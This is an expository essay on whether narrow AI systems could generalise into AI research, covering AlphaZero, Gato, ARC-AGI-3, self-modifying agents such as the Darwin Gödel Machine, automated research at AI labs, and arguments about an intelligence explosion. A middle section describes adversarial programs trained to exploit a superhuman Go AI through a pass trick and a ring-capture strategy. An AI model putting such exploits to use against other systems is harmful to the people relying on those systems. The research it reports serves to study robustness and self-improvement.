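Self-driving cars and home hubs run AI trained for particular jobs. If training for one job sometimes produced abilities far outside it, a network of such systems might become able to do AI research without anyone planning it. Whether this could happen depends on how far trained systems generalise, a word people use for three different achievements.

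A system may handle new cases of the same task, as a driving model does at a junction that wasn't in its training data. It may do a new task with the same weights, as a driving model would if it could also play chess. Or people may reuse the learning algorithm, training a new model on chess the same way they trained the driving model. Only a system that can do new tasks with the same weights could go beyond its job on its own. Reusing the algorithm produces a second narrow system, and somebody has to decide to build it.

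### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three sets of weights

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a clear case of a reusable algorithm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi, which is also called Japanese chess. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training goes like this:

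1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to pick out promising lines of play, and the search produces a better set of move probabilities.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to those from the search.
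4. The updated network plays the next games.

In symbols, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights)

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the network's own probability. Σ adds the products for all moves. The last term, in which c is a constant, keeps the weights small. Nothing in the formula is specific to any game.

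AlphaZero started from random weights and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 60 of 100 against an earlier DeepMind program for Go.

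*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The chess network has never processed a shogi position, and it has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board, which shogi allows.

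People had to give each version of AlphaZero the rules of its game and decide how to represent the board and moves. The algorithm was easy to reuse because all three games (chess, shogi and Go) have exact rules and indisputable results, and losing a million games does no harm. AI research has none of these advantages, so a fleet operator could not turn a driving system into an AI researcher simply by running AlphaZero's algorithm on it.

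### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even within a single game, superhuman skill can have gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

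The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against copies of KataGo that no longer learned, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position but had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's would have produced another ordinary Go player.

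The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game and lost it. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained another adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A visit is roughly one step of looking ahead, and at this setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a fast home computer.

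Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings of stones. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer then made a small share of its practice games start from ring positions, and the adversary stopped winning. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold. A version of KataGo from May 2024, with more than twice as much practice on rings, lost 56% of games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits. Another adversary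 exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, training KataGo against each new adversary in turn. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence helped more at 4,096 visits, where the adversary won only 4%. To test whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, the researchers built a Go program around a different type. That program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

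These are failures on new cases of the same task, since every ring position is a legal Go position. A novice can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, whereas KataGo was trained on a great many ring positions and still misjudged slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

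The experiments don't show that KataGo generalises badly on ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until an adversary trained for the purpose did. But years of success on typical cases had failed to reveal a serious fault, which is a reason for caution about a car fleet's safety record too.

### Performance and competence

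Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, explains why such failures surprise people. When a person does one thing well, we reasonably infer that they can do related things. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer either question. Brooks argues that people wrongly credit a machine with the competence a human would need to do the same task. He adds that AlphaGo, unlike a good human player, could not adapt to a small change in the rules of Go.

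Brooks's examples are out of date. Current models that accept images can answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which is no longer true.

His argument doesn't depend on the examples, though, because it is about what we can infer from a single performance. KataGo supports it well, since it beats professionals but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Inferring from failure is just as unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on some simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, so anyone who judged its mathematical ability by those games would have badly underestimated it.

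Brooks also said that machine learning needs a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem. AlphaZero had already begun to weaken that claim, and researchers then tried to use the same weights for different problems as well.

### Hundreds of tasks in one network

Gato, another DeepMind system, was an early large attempt to train one network on many tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained the network, which has 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). It could play Atari video games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights.

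The researchers converted all of Gato's data into tokens, so that words, patches of an image, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints became entries in one long sequence. They trained Gato to predict the entries that were text or actions. For most of the control tasks, the training data came from specialist programs that were already good at them, so Gato learned mostly by imitation.

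Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the specialist's level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44. Sharing one network among hundreds of tasks lowered performance, although the researchers thought a larger network might make up the difference. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

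Gato had trained on all 604 tasks, so these scores do not show whether it could do new ones. To find out, the researchers trained smaller versions of Gato on data that excluded four of the tasks. They wanted Gato to learn each missing task from a demonstration in its input, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration. They had to adjust its weights using examples of the new task instead.

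The results were mixed. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results for swinging a pole upright and for a simulated assembly job, but earlier training on only text and images made the assembly job harder to learn. For collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, adding the rest of the data to training on similar worlds made no noticeable difference. For the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any version with earlier training. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because Boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

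Gato did better on a variation of a familiar task. All its robot data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of placing a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato did not yet benefit fully from using a single network for everything.

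Later projects have mostly started from a model that already has broad knowledge. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent adapted from a language model that also accepts images. Its developers trained it on demonstrations of moving objects, navigating, playing video games and operating software. Demonstrations alone left it poor at recovering from mistakes, because experts seldom make any, so the developers added reinforcement learning.

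In one test, GEA controlled a simulated robot that had to pick up objects in scenes GEA hadn't seen in training. It succeeded 83% of the time and beat a program that had learned the task using the simulator's own data on where everything was. This is good evidence that GEA handles new cases, but weaker evidence of transfer between tasks, because its developers had trained it to pick up objects.

*OmniActor* (2025) presents an agent for both screens and robots and describes several other attempts to combine the two. One of them, NaviMaster, treats moving through a building and finding a way through an app's menus as the same kind of problem. In both, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and gets a new situation, so the same reinforcement learning can train a model on either.

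If skills learned on screens transferred well to physical machines, one general model might operate many of the devices in a home or factory. But in each of these projects, people chose the tasks, collected the demonstrations and usually supplied a model that already had broad knowledge. Robots sharing a network would not have produced that knowledge on their own.

### Why predicting text is different

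Language models can translate, write programs and explain proofs, even though their main training objective, predicting the next token, sounds as narrow as predicting where a car will be in eleven seconds.

The difference lies mostly in the data. Suppose a training text contains the words "seven tickets at £14 each came to". A model could memorise a few common prices, but it will predict the next number far more reliably if it can multiply. Elsewhere in the training data, the next word may depend on the output of a computer program, the side effects of a drug or what a character in a story doesn't yet know. Training strengthens whatever reduces prediction errors, and in such a varied collection, arithmetic or a grasp of people's motives will reduce them in very many places.

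The driving models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained had almost the same objective, since they also predicted what would come next. But their data was all about traffic, so only knowledge of traffic could reduce their errors. Thermostat readings are limited in the same way. None of them depends on whether a proof is valid, so a model can't learn to check proofs by predicting the readings. A narrow objective leads to narrow skills when the data is narrow, but with broad data it can reward almost any skill that helped to produce the data.

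The pooled records of billions of devices would be much broader, at least about the physical world. They would still contain very little of what an AI researcher needs to know, whereas the text that language models train on includes research papers and working programs. Microphones and cameras are a partial exception, since they can record people talking and working. But a company that trained a large model on such recordings would be deliberately building a general AI.

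Language models can also take on a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Gato's short input ruled out this kind of generalisation. It is hard to tell how much of a current model's range comes from this ability, because developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). OpenAI claims leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and other fields. A company can train a model specifically for any of these, so a long list of skills doesn't prove that the model could do something nobody prepared it for.

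### ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar tasks

A fairer test would use tasks that are new to the model. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135.

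The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

If a capable first-time player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model that tries things at random therefore scores almost nothing, even when it eventually succeeds.

At the launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By July GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores are from the standard harness.

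A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It shows the model the current state, sends the model's chosen action to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and keep them throughout a game, but discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each action.

Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models in general. It preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. The weights are the same in both tests, and neither harness contains hints about the games, so much of the gap seems to come from how well the model can keep track of what it has already worked out. A person would also do worse at a puzzle if they lost their train of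 thought after every move and had only their notes.

Both results are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the standard harness is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI had measured 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with similar memory features. OpenAI's headline describes a tripled score, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so even these two figures may not come from the same set of games.

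A harness can also contain a solution that people worked out. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a harness built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had devised the strategy, and it did not carry over to the second game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general memory features that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

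Astra's result is the best evidence so far that one set of weights can handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in a compact notation it had invented, which recorded where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Brooks's complaint that machines cannot adapt to a small change in a game's rules doesn't apply to a system that can work out the rules for itself.

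However, the games may be more familiar to models now than they were in March. Once the format was public, developers could train their models on similar puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, earlier versions, which used fixed puzzles, became vulnerable to such training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the previous version in 2025. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on that version in July 2026. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's success on the newer games to better reasoning.

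An independent check suggests that better reasoning is only part of the explanation. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though it can't prove what data Anthropic used. Astra may or may not have the same weakness.

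ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. AI researchers often have to choose the goal, may wait days for a result and can't be sure that repeating an experiment will give the same answer. A model that can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently probably has some of the abilities that research requires, but the games do not test whether it could design a better AI system. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement.

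## Systems that improve themselves, and what they are built from

AI models have become better at unfamiliar tasks mainly because people at AI companies kept designing and training new ones. In an intelligence explosion, AI would do a growing share of that work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the idea as a fraction:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Some of the effort comes from people and some may come from the system, so it helps to write the two separately:

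dI/dt = (E + aI) ÷ R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. E is the outside effort to improve the system. The system's own contribution to that work is aI, where a is how much each unit of its intelligence adds. R is the resistance to improvement.

Benthall notes that Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, and nobody has agreed on any since. The table below therefore uses invented numbers, with E fixed at 10, to show how growth per year depends on a and R.

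| Intelligence (I) | Only people contribute (a = 0, R = 10) | The system helps (a = 1, R = 10) | The system helps, but resistance rises (a = 1, R = I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 | 1.01 |

When a is zero, intelligence grows steadily for as long as people keep working. When a is above zero and R stays constant, every gain speeds up the next one, and growth becomes exponential. But if R rises in proportion to I, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the acceleration disappears. Benthall added this last case because Bostrom had not mentioned that resistance might increase with intelligence. Resistance may well increase if a system makes the easy improvements first.

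Even exponential growth in intelligence need not be an explosion. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Bostrom gets much faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of improving the system further, falls as intelligence (I) rises, so that R = 1/I. On Thorstad's account of that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the formula would have to break down before then, though perhaps only after a great deal of growth.

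A network of thermostats belongs in the column where a is zero, because the thermostats add nothing to the design work, however many there are. Their engineers may write better software, and records from more homes may make the engineers' job easier, which lowers R.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could, in theory, improve every part of itself. His paper *Gödel Machines* takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's software starts with three things:

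- a formal description of its own hardware and code, and of whatever it knows about its surroundings
- a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing at the goal its user has set
- a proof searcher, which systematically tries out programs that produce proofs

While the machine works on its task, the searcher looks for a proof that a rewrite of the software would increase the expected utility. If it finds one, the machine switches to the new version. The proof must also show that switching now is better than searching further for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a change that is merely better than its nearest alternatives.

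Schmidhuber explains in the essay *2006* (2007) that the rewrite may replace or even remove the proof searcher, so the method of improvement can improve too. The user sets the standard for judging a rewrite. Software alone can't make the hardware faster.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. In an example like theirs, a programming agent could add a tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse the language model inside the agent, depending on the model's training and the job it is doing. A Gödel machine that finds no proof that a change would help stays as it is.

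The required formal description would be especially hard to write for a large device network. It would have to cover millions of different products, owners who unplug them and connections that fail, all precisely enough for a proof about their future behaviour. A single laboratory computer is far easier to describe, and even there the approach has produced a theory but no practical self-improving machine.

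### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, made up of an existing language model and some ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. At first there are only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes like this:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
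2. The parent agent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to more tasks, and the most promising agents get the longest tests.
5. Agents that work and can still edit code join the archive. The rest are thrown away.

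The researchers ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in real software projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes were sensible engineering. For example, one agent could view part of a file and replace a chosen passage, instead of reading and rewriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a program that kept only its best version would have discarded them.

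To test whether improved agents were better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It made progress at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and it finished behind the full system. This is evidence that a was above zero, because agents that were better at programming also made better changes to agents. Another version, which had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, also did worse than the full system.

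The scores may be too high because the system used the same tasks to choose agents and to measure progress, so it could favour an agent that was lucky on those tasks. On Polyglot, for example, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy.

Still, much of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although nobody had used Polyglot to select it. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 33% and the original 23%.

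The results also depended heavily on the language model. The same evolved code scored from 33% to 59.5% with different models. The search did not change the models' weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the computing it would take. One run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. The best agent remained behind the leading commercial agents of the time.

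According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the later systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also revise the procedure that makes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is likely to be. The ordinary score measures an agent's own programming ability, but the best programmer in the archive won't necessarily produce the best descendants.

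### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a similar search to improve programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. A user supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. To pack circles into a square, for example, the user might supply a first program that places them in rows and an evaluator that checks that none overlap and measures how large they are.

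A language model then proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores each result and returns only the highest-ranking correct programs to the database. It also keeps some variety, for instance by maintaining separate populations of programs, so that it doesn't spend all its time refining one early idea.

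The language model can produce nonsense without doing much harm, because the evaluator rejects it. The method is therefore very useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new results about how hard it is to find approximate answers to two well-known problems, one of which is the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. DeepMind told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve had helped to improve the design of AI chips (*New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*).

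The chips complete a kind of loop, since better chips can train and run better language models, which can propose better designs. But people have to manufacture the chips and train the next model. During a search, AlphaEvolve improves the program under test but doesn't change its own language model, evaluator or search procedure, so finding a better way to pack circles doesn't make it better at searching.

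The evaluator can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to state and adjusting the scoring to guide the search towards valid solutions. A program that scores well is useless if the score measures the wrong thing. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud service, but customers still have to decide what they want to improve.

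### AI research at the laboratories

The biggest self-improvement loop is now the ordinary work of AI companies, where models help design and test their successors. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this loop produces new weights. It also includes thousands of people, and the companies supply most of the evidence about it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The exact percentage is hard to interpret because people still supervised the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are too high, an increase this large in six months probably reflects a real change in how the company works.

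OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out, under human direction, a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also OpenAI's own measurement, and its post *Research acceleration* states that people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, though a system that needs such help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

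*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other signs that AI is contributing more. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures how much OpenAI uses the models, and a company might use something heavily before knowing how well it works.

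Estimates of the time saved vary a lot. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. An experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them slower.

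Despite all this activity, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is easier to reconcile with the 26% figure than it may seem. Suppose that the work Claude leads took no time at all, while the other 74% took as long as before:

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Research would then go about 35% faster. The calculation is crude because it leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead and the time people spend supervising the work that Claude leads. But it shows how AI can take over a quarter of a job without doubling the overall speed.

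### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers reach the same ability with less training compute. They report that the compute needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With more efficient methods, the same computers can train a more capable model, which may help find still better methods.

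For this loop to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, progress must keep speeding up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more computers. That requires:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

All three terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The answer comes from these steps:

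1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while research effort (people and computing together) has also roughly tripled. So the return to research is about 1.
2. According to data from Epoch AI, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the formula, this gives a value of 6.5 for the last term.
3. The middle term must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

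The threshold makes intuitive sense. If research effort had to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling, a year's gain of 7 points must be enough to triple the effort by itself.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's report of a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point:

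4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is well below the 15% threshold. At 9% per point, a year's gain of 7 points would less than double research effort, rather than triple it. To meet the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make researchers roughly nine times as productive.

The real figure is probably lower than 9%, because the fourfold estimate is very likely too high and because faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research equally. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They call their calculation very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

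Progress can continue below the threshold because AI companies keep hiring people and buying computers, and better models bring in money for more of both. The 9% estimate leaves out this economic loop. It means only that, on present evidence, the technical loop would slow down if the number of people and computers stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making training programs run faster, since a computer can measure their speed, but remain mediocre at work that is harder to score. The acceleration might also end once the parts that are easy to improve are nearly perfect. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

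### Objections to an explosion

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will probably become more intelligent than people, but doubts that this would start runaway growth. He thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion confuse being good at a task with being good at improving your ability to do it. Better speech recognition, for instance, had done nothing to improve deep learning, the method behind it, and every advance in that method had come from people.

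This is a strong argument against an intelligent fleet of cars, and it was a fair description of AI in 2016. It is weaker against systems that write programs, because AI systems consist largely of programs. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same skill to solve the test problems and to change itself, and the comparison with a fixed agent suggests that getting better at the problems also made it better at changing itself. Walsh could fairly reply that the learning algorithm never changed. Work at AI companies does include changing learning algorithms, but the systems there still rely on people.

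Another objection is that improvements become harder to find, so a system can improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half as large as the one before. If the first raises intelligence from 1 to 1.5, the next two raise it to 1.75 and then 1.875, and it never passes 2.

Thorstad supports this objection with evidence from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by spending far more on research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and the stock runs low even if a better fisherman catches more.

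Chalmers gives little support for the opposite view. He suggested that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to an even larger increase in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more capable than an average person but could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage in designing machines was modest.

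The stronger reply is that diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues account for them and still find acceleration possible if capability adds to research effort quickly enough. In their figures, research effort had to triple every year just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, as Thorstad would expect. But an AI that multiplied research effort fast enough could supply that increase.

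Edward Felten made a related argument from chess on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, yet chess ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like chess, a machine twice as intelligent might be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten considers the case in which intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log I. It would then grow roughly like T × log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

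However, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Felten explains that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

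So we can't use chess ratings to determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It is more useful to ask how much a more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues measure that loop as a whole, so the choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the result. Their current findings are consistent with Felten's doubts, but are based on evidence about AI research instead of an analogy with chess.

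Benthall's limits on self-modification apply to an agent that predicts the world by combining its prior expectations with data. He finds four ways in which it might improve:

- It could calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, but only as fast as its hardware allows.
- It could start with better expectations, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
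- It could get better data, but that means interacting with the world.

This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent by thinking about itself in isolation, but AI companies also buy new chips, collect data and run experiments. All of that takes time and money, which may make resistance rise as a system improves. The argument also doesn't establish how far away the limits are, and current systems may be a very long way from perfect calculation. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive.

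The objection about bottlenecks best fits the evidence from the laboratories. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, but the whole process becomes only ten times faster because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In AI research, the slow step may be the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A thousand automated researchers would still have to wait for computers to test their ideas, unless they were good enough to need fewer tests.

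Thorstad also argues that it would take extraordinary evidence to show that growth will continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and nobody has evidence for that. But he allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. An AI might greatly exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual work without being a thousand times more intelligent by any measure. The objections therefore count heavily against a sudden and unlimited explosion, but much less against AI that becomes superhuman through years of partly automated research.

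### What the working systems share with each other but not with device networks

The Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and the research at AI companies all start with a language model that can already write programs. The model proposes changes that have a reasonable chance of working. Thermostats, routers and cameras contain nothing that can propose such changes. Engineers could make them alter their own software at random and keep whatever worked, as biological evolution does with genes, but nearly all random changes to a program break it or do nothing useful.

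The working systems also have something they can change and a way to test the result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can edit its own code and is tested on programming tasks. AlphaEvolve edits a program supplied by its user and tests it with an evaluator. AI companies can change almost everything about their models, including the weights, and test the changes in a long series of experiments. Most household devices can't change their own software, and their readings could only measure how well they do jobs such as heating a house.

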